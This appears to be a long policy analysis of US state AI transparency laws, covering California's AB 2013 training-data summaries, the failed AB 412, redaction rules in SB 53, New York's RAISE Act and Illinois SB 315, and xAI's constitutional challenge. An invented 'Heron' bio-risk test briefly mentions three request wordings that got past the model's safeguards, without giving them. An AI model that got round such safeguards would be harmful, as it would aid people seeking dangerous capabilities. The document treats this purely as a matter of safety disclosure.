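The third gap is between disclosure and a change in what companies do. Consumers may not understand a summary, or may find that every competing model was trained on the same internet data. Companies can also satisfy a rule with statements that commit them to nothing. Shen and colleagues report that after US labelling rules began to cover sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting was less risky for companies. Saying that a dataset "may be protected by copyright" similarly protects the developer but doesn't help the reader, because it is true of almost any large dataset.

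Trade-secret lobbying only partly explains why the law reveals so little. The bill never included an enforcement agency or a standard format for the disclosures. Oakland Privacy warned in April 2024 that the format would be a problem, fearing that the documents would be too technical for anyone but engineers. The documents companies published are instead too general to be useful even to engineers.

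### What honesty could cost

A developer deciding how much to publish has to weigh the penalty for a vague disclosure against the cost of lawsuits that a frank one might invite. Given the sums involved, Shen and colleagues think a company could rationally choose to break the disclosure law.

US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Authors can claim these statutory damages without proving how much they lost, but generally only if they registered the work in time. Most cases never reach an award. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company settled claims over books it had downloaded from pirate sites by setting up a $1.5 billion fund. Each author in the case could expect about $3,000, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026). By May 2026 many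 authors had opted out, and the court wanted more argument on the terms before deciding whether to approve them.

The invented company behind Heron trained its model on 200,000 novels. Suppose it downloaded them from a pirate site, and that 100,000 of the authors, with one novel each, had registered their copyrights in time.

| Outcome | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vague summary, counted as one violation | 1 × $2,500 | $2,500 |
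| Vague summary, counted as one violation a day for a year | 365 × $2,500 | $912,500 |
| Lowest statutory damages | 100,000 × $750 | $75 million |
| Settlement at Anthropic's rate | 100,000 × $3,000 | $300 million |
| Highest damages without wilful infringement | 100,000 × $30,000 | $3 billion |
| Highest damages for wilful infringement | 100,000 × $150,000 | $15 billion |

The company became liable when it copied the books, so naming the pirate site would not make it liable. But naming the site might raise the chance that the authors find out and sue. If it raised the chance of a $300 million settlement by a third of a percentage point, the company's expected costs would rise by $1 million, which is more than a year of daily fines.

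The result assumes that the company pirated the novels. If it had bought and scanned them, it might owe nothing under the *Bartz* ruling and could be frank about its sources. The incentive to be vague is therefore strongest for the companies with the most to hide. The result also depends on how a court would count violations, which AB 2013 does not settle. If each Californian customer counted as a violation, a company with 120,000 customers would face penalties of $300 million, and the incentive to stay silent would largely disappear.

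### Lawsuits or competitors?

The evidence that developers hide training data from copyright lawyers is mostly indirect, because they rarely admit to it. The Senate's 2024 analysis quotes one investigation's finding that many companies avoid documenting their training data even internally, for fear of what they would find. Competition does not easily explain this, since an internal record need not reach a rival. The National Law Review lists both lawsuits and competition as reasons for withholding sources.

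Competition is a better-supported explanation for the secrecy than fear of copyright suits. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, before most of the suits were filed, it cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for refusing to describe the training data. Businesses also have plausible reasons to guard their methods. Goodwin, which advises technology companies, calls the selection and cleaning of data a model's "secret recipe".

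The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a rough test. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere began it in 2023 to score leading developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, including the size, sources and copyright status of their data. Three of its original authors are also Shen's co-authors. If lawsuits were the main cause of secrecy, developers should have disclosed less about their data as the suits multiplied, while still disclosing about as much on other subjects.

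The scores don't follow that pattern. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, while new suits were arriving, and then fell to 40 in December 2025. However, the editions aren't directly comparable. For the 2024 edition, developers could submit information they had not published before, which raised their scores. The 2025 edition used different questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. It also found developers especially secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their products. The number of chips a company used isn't grounds for a copyright suit, so something other than copyright must account for part of the secrecy.

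Competition doesn't fully explain the lack of detail, however. By the time Anthropic wrote its AB 2013 document, the court in *Bartz* had already made public that the company downloaded books from pirate libraries, yet Johnston found no specific mention of them in the document. A competitor would have learned nothing new from such a mention. Anthropic may have feared further claims, or just decided to write as little as possible. Most likely, competition explains the general silence about data and methods, while lawsuits make developers more careful about naming particular sources.

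### AB 412, a bill to let artists ask

In February 2025 Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412, which would have given copyright holders something close to the membership query that AB 2013 lacks. The bill's last version, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), would have let the owner of a registered work ask a developer whether it had used the work to develop a model. The developer would have 30 days to search its records and list the matches, including altered copies such as a cropped photograph or an excerpt from a book. A developer that missed the deadline would risk damages of at least $1,000 a day, but would first get 30 days' notice to comply.

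The Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill so that creators could find out whether developers had used their work. The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of an artist who finds an AI-generated image very similar to her own. Similarity alone does not prove copying, so she would have to file an expensive lawsuit to find out whether the developer had her picture. The Concept Art Association said a search could also clear a developer of a mistaken accusation. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Bauer-Kahan told a committee that the bill "doesn't change copyright law at all".

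The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, called the bill's demands impossible (EFF, 2026). Developers would have to work out which of the countless photos and posts they had collected were on the copyright register, which has no reliable system for automated searching. A work might also be registered after the developer had checked. EFF worried that independent programmers who modify existing models would face the same duties as large companies. It also thought the bill unnecessary because copyright owners had already filed more than 100 lawsuits.

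EFF was responding to the 28 May version. The 30 June version addresses much of EFF's first objection, because the owner has to supply the registration number and the developer only has to look for that work. The worry about small developers is more convincing, because the final version exempted models trained entirely on free public datasets or licensed works, and university research models, but not an independent programmer's commercial model trained on scraped data. The 100 lawsuits are also weak evidence about the artists who could not afford to sue.

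Other opponents warned that AB 412 could expose proprietary information and impose heavy penalties for small errors. They also argued that federal copyright law overrides the bill. The Judiciary Committee thought the Copyright Act's express ban on state rights equivalent to copyright probably did not apply, because the bill gave owners information but no control over their works. It was less sure whether a court would see the bill as an obstacle to the Act's wider purposes.

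Another weakness of AB 412 was that developers had to search only the datasets and records they still kept, and the bill did not require them to keep any training data. A company that destroyed its data after training would have little to search.

The bill could have helped safety evaluators by accident. Someone who wrote a set of test questions and registered the copyright could, in principle, have asked every commercial developer whether its training data included those questions. An evaluator looking for dangerous material in the training data would have had no such right unless she owned the copyright to that material.

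OpenAI opposed this kind of disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reported that Mark Gray, the company's copyright policy counsel, pointed legislators instead to its growing cooperation with rights holders, such as a contract with the Associated Press. The bill still passed the Assembly by 45 to 16 in May 2025 and the Senate Judiciary Committee by 12 to 0 in June 2026. On 3 August, according to LegiScan's *Generative artificial intelligence*, senators placed it on the suspense file, where the Appropriations Committee holds bills before deciding which may advance. Ten days later the committee held it back, which stopped it for the session. No reason appears in the legislative record, so OpenAI's opposition, the doubts about federal law and the burden on small companies all remain possible explanations.

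### What courts can extract

Without AB 412, a creator who wants to know whether a particular work was used for training has to sue and use discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the court allowed authors to inspect OpenAI's training data, which goes far beyond what AB 2013 requires.

Litigation has also revealed more about training data than California's AB 2013 summaries, which include none of the following details. The judge in *Bartz* found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, and kept some that it never used for training. According to the ruling in *Kadrey*, Meta tried to license books from publishers, found it harder than expected and turned to pirate libraries with Mark Zuckerberg's approval.

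EFF concludes that uncertainty about training data has not stopped copyright owners from going to court, and that judges have sometimes made assumptions against AI companies where the facts were unclear. But going to court is easier for a publisher with a legal department than for an illustrator. Inspecting training data is also technically difficult. Shen and colleagues warn that searching for exact phrases would miss paraphrases and translations. Checking a model's answers is not conclusive either, because models can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on it.

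What discovery reveals also depends on the legal claim. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were authors seeking compensation for their books, so they had no reason to ask whether either company had filtered papers on making pathogens out of its training data.

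## What can developers black out of their safety documents?

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish their methods of testing for catastrophic risks and summaries of the results. Each state lets developers redact these documents first, on the same grounds, and the redaction provisions in the three laws are worded almost identically. Only Illinois guarantees that someone outside the company, an auditor the company hires, will see the unredacted versions.

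### The three clauses

A developer may remove a passage when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects.

The table compares California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act (as printed in the State Senate's *S. 8828*), and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

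| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer describe and justify redactions? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Same | Same |
| How long must it keep the redacted information? | Five years | Five years | Five years |
| Can officials see it? | No express right | No express right, but a new state office may make rules requiring developers to send in their frameworks | No express right; officials get the audit report with redactions |
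| Can anyone else outside the company see it? | No | No | The yearly auditor, from 2028 |
| Can anyone challenge a redaction? | No set procedure; the Attorney General can sue over a document that does not comply | Same | Same |

Because redactions must be "necessary", a framework with unnecessary ones arguably does not comply with the law. An Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A false justification for a redaction might also break the ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. But the Attorney General sees the same redacted document as the public, and would need some reason for suspicion before going to court.

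Illinois officials can ask for the auditor's report, but the developer may redact that too. The law exempts "any unredacted version" in officials' possession from public-records requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to have a full copy. But no clause requires a developer to provide one.

The laws that New York and Illinois eventually passed do not give their Attorneys General the right to request the unredacted document. Commentary on the earlier bills can therefore be misleading. In September 2025, for example, Hattingh reported that every state he compared except California would give its Attorney General that right.

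### How officials lost the right to look

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given officials more access. Developers would have submitted redacted records to the Attorney General, who could have asked for the full versions, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing. The committee's long extract from the veto message does not mention trade secrets. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings.

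Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. By July 2025, SB 53 had a redaction clause much like the final one and gave the Attorney General no right to unredacted copies. Wiener presented redaction as part of the bill's design, telling the committee that developers would publish their protocols "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". The clause stayed almost the same after that, while the documents it applied to changed.

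| Subject | SB 53 in early July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describe testing and safeguards "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Risk assessments before release | Publish the results | Publish summaries of the assessments and results |
| Outside testers | Publish how much access they had, and any limits on what they could disclose | Publish the extent of their involvement |
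| Reproducibility | Explain how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No requirement |
| Risks from the company's own use of a model | Publish the assessments | Send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |

The committee wrote in its September analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it.

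This is good evidence that opponents as a group won the changes, but the committee did not link any change to a particular group or motive. A company might resist publishing assessments of its internal models because the assessments would reveal unreleased products, because they take work to prepare, or because they might make the company look bad.

New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. Developers would have had to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. They would also have had to make that copy available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend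 it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced the whole article with a text modelled on SB 53, removing the officials' right to see unredacted protocols.

Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors claimed that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to "kill or water down" its safety requirements. Neither account shows that anyone objected specifically to official access.

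New York may have lost the right by copying California. Section 1422 of the amended act requires developers to send officials their assessments of internal use, but the public-records exemption for those assessments refers to section 1421. The matching reference in SB 53 is correct, so someone probably copied the sentence without updating it. But copying doesn't fully explain the loss, because the negotiators kept other provisions that went further than California's, such as a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and could have kept this one.

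The Illinois bill that Hattingh read in 2025 let the Attorney General request the full document. SB 315 took its present form later, when a floor amendment replaced its original text before the Senate passed it in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. It now gives a private auditor access that state officials lack, though the texts do not show who wanted this arrangement.

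### Incident reports

The redaction clauses cover only documents that developers publish. Incident reports go to officials, and California, New York and Illinois all exempt them from public-records law, so a journalist cannot use that law to get even a redacted copy. The reports are also short. The official form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

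The California Legislature justified this exemption by finding that making the reports public could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is good while an attack is under way or a flaw remains unfixed, but it is weaker several years later, and none of the three exemptions expires.

Trade secrets next affect what officials pass on. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets before sending an incident report to another part of government, while New York's office "may consider" them. In all three states, officials must also keep trade secrets out of the annual reports they compile from anonymised incidents. California's first annual report is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

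The same exemptions cover assessments of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. The July draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publish these assessments and mark any redactions, but now the public doesn't see them even in redacted form. This change probably hides more than the redaction clause would have, and it affects models that may be more capable than any the company has released.

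### Hattingh's two worries

Hattingh's first worry is that a valid secrecy claim can hide information the public needs, such as how a safety test works. Nobody can be sure in advance which details will matter. The bills Hattingh read favoured secrecy in every such conflict, and so do the enacted laws, since none of them contains the public-interest exception he proposed.

His second worry is that doubtful claims will go untested. None of the laws defines an adequate justification, so a developer might offer only a single sentence. Companies in other industries have claimed secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures and the algorithms that courts use in sentencing. Without a procedure for testing AI developers' claims, the law in effect treats them as valid.

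Outside review would help with the second worry but not the first. A reviewer who found that a testing method really was a trade secret would have to leave it blacked out, however much the public needed to know. Hattingh also fears that protecting trade secrets without exception now could strengthen a constitutional challenge to stricter disclosure laws later.

Hattingh accepts that some redaction is justified, and the strongest reason for it is security. A published list of requests that defeat a model's safeguards would be most useful to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Publishing the questions from a dangerous-capability test could also make the test unreliable if later models trained on them.

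Redaction may also make developers more candid. An engineer who knows the whole document will be public may leave out an embarrassing or sensitive detail, but might include it if the company can black it out of the public copy. This candour helps outsiders only if one of them reads the full copy. In California, it would mostly benefit the company's own staff, or a court if a case ever reached one. In Illinois, the auditor would benefit too.

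Developers have another reason to keep their frameworks vague, and redaction doesn't remove it. All three states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, including any commitments it has redacted, so a framework that promises little carries the least legal risk.

### Redacting a biological-risk test

Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, has drafted this paragraph for the report it must publish when it releases the model:

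> We tested whether Heron helps novices plan the production of a dangerous virus. Forty biology students worked for two days, half with Heron and half with a search engine. The Heron group completed 31 percent of the steps and the search engine group 19 percent. The 12-point difference is below our threshold of 15. We graded the plans with a new scoring model trained on records of failed laboratory work. Three wordings of the request, listed below, got past Heron's safeguards. We tested an early version of Heron and did not repeat the test on the version we are releasing.

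Since the grounds for redaction are the same in all three states, the company could make the same cuts in each.

| Passage | Best ground for removing it | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students and length of the test | Trade secret | Weak, because a competitor gains little from knowing it |
| Results and threshold | Trade secret or public safety | Weak, because the law requires a summary of the results and these figures don't help anyone make a virus |
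| Scoring model | Trade secret | Strong, if the method is new and a competitor could copy it from the description |
| Wordings that got past the safeguards | Public safety | Strong, at least until the company fixes the problem |
| Testing only an early version | Trade secret | Very weak, because its main effect is to embarrass the company |

The two strong claims illustrate Hattingh's first worry. Without the sentence on the scoring model, a biologist cannot tell whether the grading behind the 12-point difference was any good. Removing the wordings does less harm, as long as the reader still learns that there were three.

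The last sentence illustrates his second worry. It may be the most important in the paragraph, because further training could have made the released model more capable than the one the students used. Suppose the company removed that sentence and the one on the scoring model, and wrote, "We have redacted two sentences about our evaluation methods to protect trade secrets." Readers could not tell that only one of the two trade-secret claims was sound.

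In California, only the company would know what the two redacted sentences said. New York's office could require developers to submit their frameworks, but these sentences come from a report on a particular model, so the office would need a broader rule to get them. That rule would also have to specify unredacted copies, which the act doesn't mention. An Illinois auditor would be entitled to read both sentences and could object to the second redaction, because the audit covers compliance with the redaction clause.

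### Why vague writing can hide more

The company has an easier option than redaction. It could replace the whole paragraph with this:

> We assessed Heron's biological capabilities using human participants and automated grading. We concluded that the model remains below our threshold for additional safeguards.

This version contains no black bars, but it leaves out the results, the threshold, the failed safeguards and the fact that the company tested an early model. When a company redacts information, readers can see that something is missing, and the company must give a reason and keep the missing information for five years. These duties don't apply to information that the company never wrote into the document.

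An Attorney General could argue that two sentences are too little to count as a summary of the assessment and its results. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures. New York requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", but for the report on each model it requires only summaries, as California does. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which makes them easier to compare but no more informative.

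The number of redactions a developer marks is a poor measure of its openness under SB 53, which has required developers to publish safety documents since January 2026. A low count could mean that the company is open or that its documents were too vague to need redacting. A company that describes a test in full but removes three dangerous prompts would have a higher count than one that publishes only a two-sentence summary. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to file a list of their redactions, and the state's annual reports will cover incidents and whistleblower complaints instead.

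A better check would compare each document with the July 2025 draft of SB 53 to see which of the draft's questions the developer answers anyway. It would ask whether the document gives the results themselves, explains how much access outside testers had and whether they were free to speak, and would let an outsider reproduce the assessment. Comparing developers this way matters because model cards, the documents they publish with new models, already varied widely before the law. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that this variation could make some models look safer than others only because their developers had disclosed different amounts.

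The committee's July amendments to SB 53 would have addressed vague frameworks by requiring an independent auditor to check each large developer's protocol every year from 2030. The auditor would have looked for violations and reported any part of the protocol that was not "stated clearly enough to determine whether" the developer had complied. The September amendments removed the audits. Illinois has since adopted audits, but its auditors do not have to report whether a framework is clear enough to audit.

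## Can a company refuse disclosure on constitutional grounds?

US companies can also challenge a disclosure law in court, using two main constitutional arguments. One is that forcing them to reveal a trade secret is a taking, meaning the government has seized or destroyed private property and owes compensation. The other is that the law compels speech, which the First Amendment limits.

Neither argument gives a company a general right to refuse disclosure. They work best against a law that exposes a real secret without any way to protect it, or that makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject. xAI is using both against AB 2013, California's training-data law. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and the appeals court had not ruled by 28 November, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

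### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data on its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell them. Federal law let the agency publish some of the data and rely on it when a competitor applied to sell a similar product. Monsanto said this destroyed its trade secrets.

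The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. But disclosure was a taking only if Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the data would stay secret. That depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when the company submitted the data, and Congress had changed the law twice.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | Would disclosure be a taking? |
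|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | It made no promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the agency had to protect them | Yes, if it broke that promise |
| From October 1978 | The agency could disclose health and safety data | No |

Even for the middle period, the Court refused to block the law, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards.

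The Court reasoned in part that Monsanto got permission to sell pesticides in return for its data. That reasoning is less secure since *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that being allowed to sell an ordinary product, such as raisins, is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. Nobody needs a licence to sell a chatbot in California, so a developer could argue that advance warning of a disclosure rule does not defeat its claim.

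Tobacco companies won a similar case in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required them to give its health department a list of the ingredients in each brand, in order of quantity. The department could publish the lists if it thought this might reduce health risks. The federal appeals court in Boston held that the law took the companies' trade secrets without compensation.

The judges in *Reilly* applied the *Penn Central* (1978) test for regulations that reduce the value of property without seizing it. They weighed the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Publishing a recipe would help competitors copy a brand, and Massachusetts had shown only that publication might do some good.

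Drug companies lost a constitutional challenge to an Oregon law in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025). The law requires them to report price information to a state agency, including the reasons for large price increases. The agency publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. A federal judge ruled for the industry's trade association, PhRMA, on both its property and speech claims. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, Oregon and seven other western states, reversed. It accepted that publication would destroy a secret's value, but upheld the system, which lets officials decide case by case whether the public needs the information. PhRMA then asked the Supreme Court for a stay. The application was still pending in July 2026.

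### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to leave out information, even plain facts. How much protection a company gets depends on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | Case behind it | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | A lawyer's advertisement promised that losing clients would owe no legal fees, without mentioning court costs; the Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing fact | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
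| *Central Hudson* (1980), or intermediate scrutiny | New York banned electricity companies from promoting the use of power; the Court struck down the ban | Other limits on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Many cases | Most noncommercial speech that the state regulates because of its content | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

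Both sides argue most over whether the speech is commercial, because states usually win under *Zauderer* and usually lose under strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court has described commercial speech as speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. A legally required company report doesn't fit that description well. In *Stolfi*, however, the Ninth Circuit said courts had developed that definition for advertising, and it treated the drug-price reports as commercial because they gave economic facts about particular products.

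The same court had ruled the other way in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X challenged the law. The court held that the reports were probably noncommercial speech, because they would reveal a company's "policy views on intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the law required more than California needed to inform users about moderation policies.

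*X Corp.* was narrower than it might seem. The court said a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech. It objected to AB 587 because the law made companies take a position on subjects the state had chosen. A court could treat a safety framework either way, because the framework describes policies the developer has already adopted but must also cover topics the legislature has listed.

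### xAI's case against AB 2013

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company set out its arguments in full two weeks later, in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

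In its motion, xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and the methods used to clean them. Some of the sources are public, but a novel combination of public information can also be a trade secret. xAI says it protects the information with confidentiality agreements, security tests and time-limited access for employees who need it. Other courts have shielded training data during lawsuits, including in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*.

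xAI then makes two property arguments. The more ambitious is that AB 2013 is a taking automatically, with no need to weigh *Penn Central*'s three factors. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property when it let union organisers onto their land, because it took away the owners' right to keep others out. A trade secret consists of little else but the right to keep others out, so xAI argues that publishing one must be a taking as well.

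xAI's fallback argument relies on *Penn Central*. xAI began investing in its data in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and the law covers models released as far back as January 2022. *Monsanto* helps xAI most on this point. Sokhansanj (2026) agrees in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that applying the law to earlier models could strengthen the takings claim. The claim is weaker for models that xAI began developing after the governor signed the law in September 2024.

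AB 2013 also lacks the protections in Oregon's drug-price law. It doesn't let a developer mark anything as confidential, and no official decides whether the public needs to know a particular secret. xAI quotes *Reilly* for the rule that a state must show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable secrets. xAI's argument would be serious if California demanded a detailed list of sources.

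California probably does not demand that much. On 30 December 2025, xAI posted a short summary that it says reveals no trade secrets. It sued because it feared that the state would find the summary inadequate. Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also published general disclosures, and that if the Attorney General accepts those, xAI will have to show why complying would burden it more than its competitors.

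In its free-speech argument, xAI compares AB 2013 to the law in *X Corp.* and says strict scrutiny should apply. It notes that legislators hoped the disclosures would help people find bias in training data, and argues that the state is really trying to influence models' output. It also objects that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems favour some viewpoints over others. Sokhansanj finds the argument about exemptions weak, and notes that AB 2013 doesn't require anyone to report on bias.

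xAI has a better argument about usefulness. Consumers want to know how well a model performs, it says, and test reports tell them more than a list of datasets could. Shen and colleagues' work on data transparency gives this some support, because they found that the summaries cannot answer many of the questions people actually have. But the argument partly contradicts the property claim. The vaguer the required summary, the less it helps consumers, but also the less likely it is to reveal a secret.

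Finally, xAI argues that AB 2013 is too vague to follow because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and doesn't make clear whether a "high-level summary" should be "100 words or 100 pages". Published summaries range from OpenAI's 250 words to Anthropic's much longer document, which suggests that the objection is fair. It is less clear that the vagueness justifies blocking the law rather than waiting for the state or a court to explain it.

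### The March ruling and the appeal

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. On the property claim, he accepted that dataset details could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general and abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). On the speech claim, he treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

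This was a preliminary ruling, and a more specific complaint might do better on the property claim. xAI could describe its secrets to the judge in a sealed filing without revealing them to competitors.

xAI appealed instead, and Bernal paused the case in his court. In its opening brief of May 2026, the company argued that commercial speech covers only proposals to do business, and that it has no economic motive to publish a training-data summary. It also tried to distinguish *Stolfi*, which concerned reports to a government agency, whereas AB 2013 makes a company address the public directly.

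California replied in July that the summaries are factual statements about a product, that they help people compare AI systems and that xAI had still not identified a secret it would have to publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit group, supported the state in a brief joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. The group pointed out that the law requires food and drug companies to disclose saturated fat and dangerous side effects because they don't want to publicise them. It gave little weight to the distinction from *Stolfi*, because Oregon's agency publishes most of what it receives.

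The group also pointed to an awkward comparison that xAI's lawyers made at the February hearing, when they likened training data to ingredients to support the trade-secret claim. The comparison helps xAI's property argument because it fits *Reilly*, where tobacco companies kept their ingredients secret. But it hurts xAI's speech argument because ingredient labels are also a standard example of a disclosure that the First Amendment allows.

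The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also took California's side. It argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Its support matters because one might expect a group that defends the First Amendment to side with the company.

According to Popular AI, xAI argued in its September reply that competitors could use an incomplete list of its sources to learn which data to gather. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard for California because almost any fact about a company might interest some customer.

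### What the climate ruling suggests

The Ninth Circuit had given a partial answer nine days earlier in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge by business groups to two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would require those with more than $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. A divided panel let part of SB 253 stand and found the rest of the scheme probably unconstitutional.

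| Required disclosure | Kind of speech | Test | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Lawful |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and others it does not control | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Unlawful |
| Climate-related financial risks | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Unlawful |

The judges upheld the first group because companies would be disclosing facts about their own operations that matter to investors. No company had to "endorse the State's climate-policy positions", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). California also had evidence that the reports work, from studies that found emissions fell about 7 to 8 percent under similar rules.

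This reasoning mostly favours AB 2013. A developer's training data is part of its own operations, and the developer usually knows where the data came from. Data bought through a broker might be an exception, because the developer would have to rely on what the broker told it, much as a company has to estimate its suppliers' emissions.

But xAI can also use the ruling. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court rejected another of the state's aims, to prevent misleading climate claims, because the record did not support it. California will similarly need to show that training-data summaries help consumers, and the thin documents companies have published so far are poor evidence of that.

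The ruling is more worrying for safety laws. The court objected to SB 261 because the law made companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. Morrison Foerster describes these as "subjective, value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject". A developer that assesses the risk of an AI catastrophe also has to make predictions about a subject on which people strongly disagree.

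In the invented example of Heron, the developer tested its model on biology students. "The Heron group completed 31 percent of the steps" is a fact about that test, much like a company's figure for its own emissions. A report that a user got past the model's safeguards is also factual. "Heron is unlikely to help anyone cause mass deaths" is a prediction, and "the remaining risk is acceptable" is a value judgment. A law that required only the two factual statements would be easier to defend than one that required all four.

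SB 53 requires some of each. Its supporters could reply that a developer chooses its own thresholds and describes a product it controls, while SB 261 required companies to report on the effects of the climate and of other people's decisions. They could also cite the passage in *X Corp.* on existing policies, since several developers published safety frameworks before any law required it. The distinction between SB 53 and SB 261 seems reasonable, but no court has yet ruled on it.

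The climate ruling may not last, because the losing parties could ask a larger Ninth Circuit panel to rehear the case or ask the Supreme Court to review it. Unless one of those courts changes the ruling, the judges deciding xAI's appeal normally have to follow it.

### What a loss for California would mean for safety laws

If xAI won, the effect on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would depend on the court's reasons. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts most fear a broad First Amendment ruling, and that a ruling based on property or vagueness would probably threaten other AI laws less.

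| Reason for an xAI victory | Likely effect on the safety laws |
|---|---|
| AB 2013 takes trade secrets | Small, because all three laws let developers redact them |
| "High-level summary" is too vague | Probably small, though these laws also leave the detail of some summaries open |
| The disclosures do too little for consumers to pass intermediate scrutiny | Moderate, because states would need evidence that publication reduces risk |
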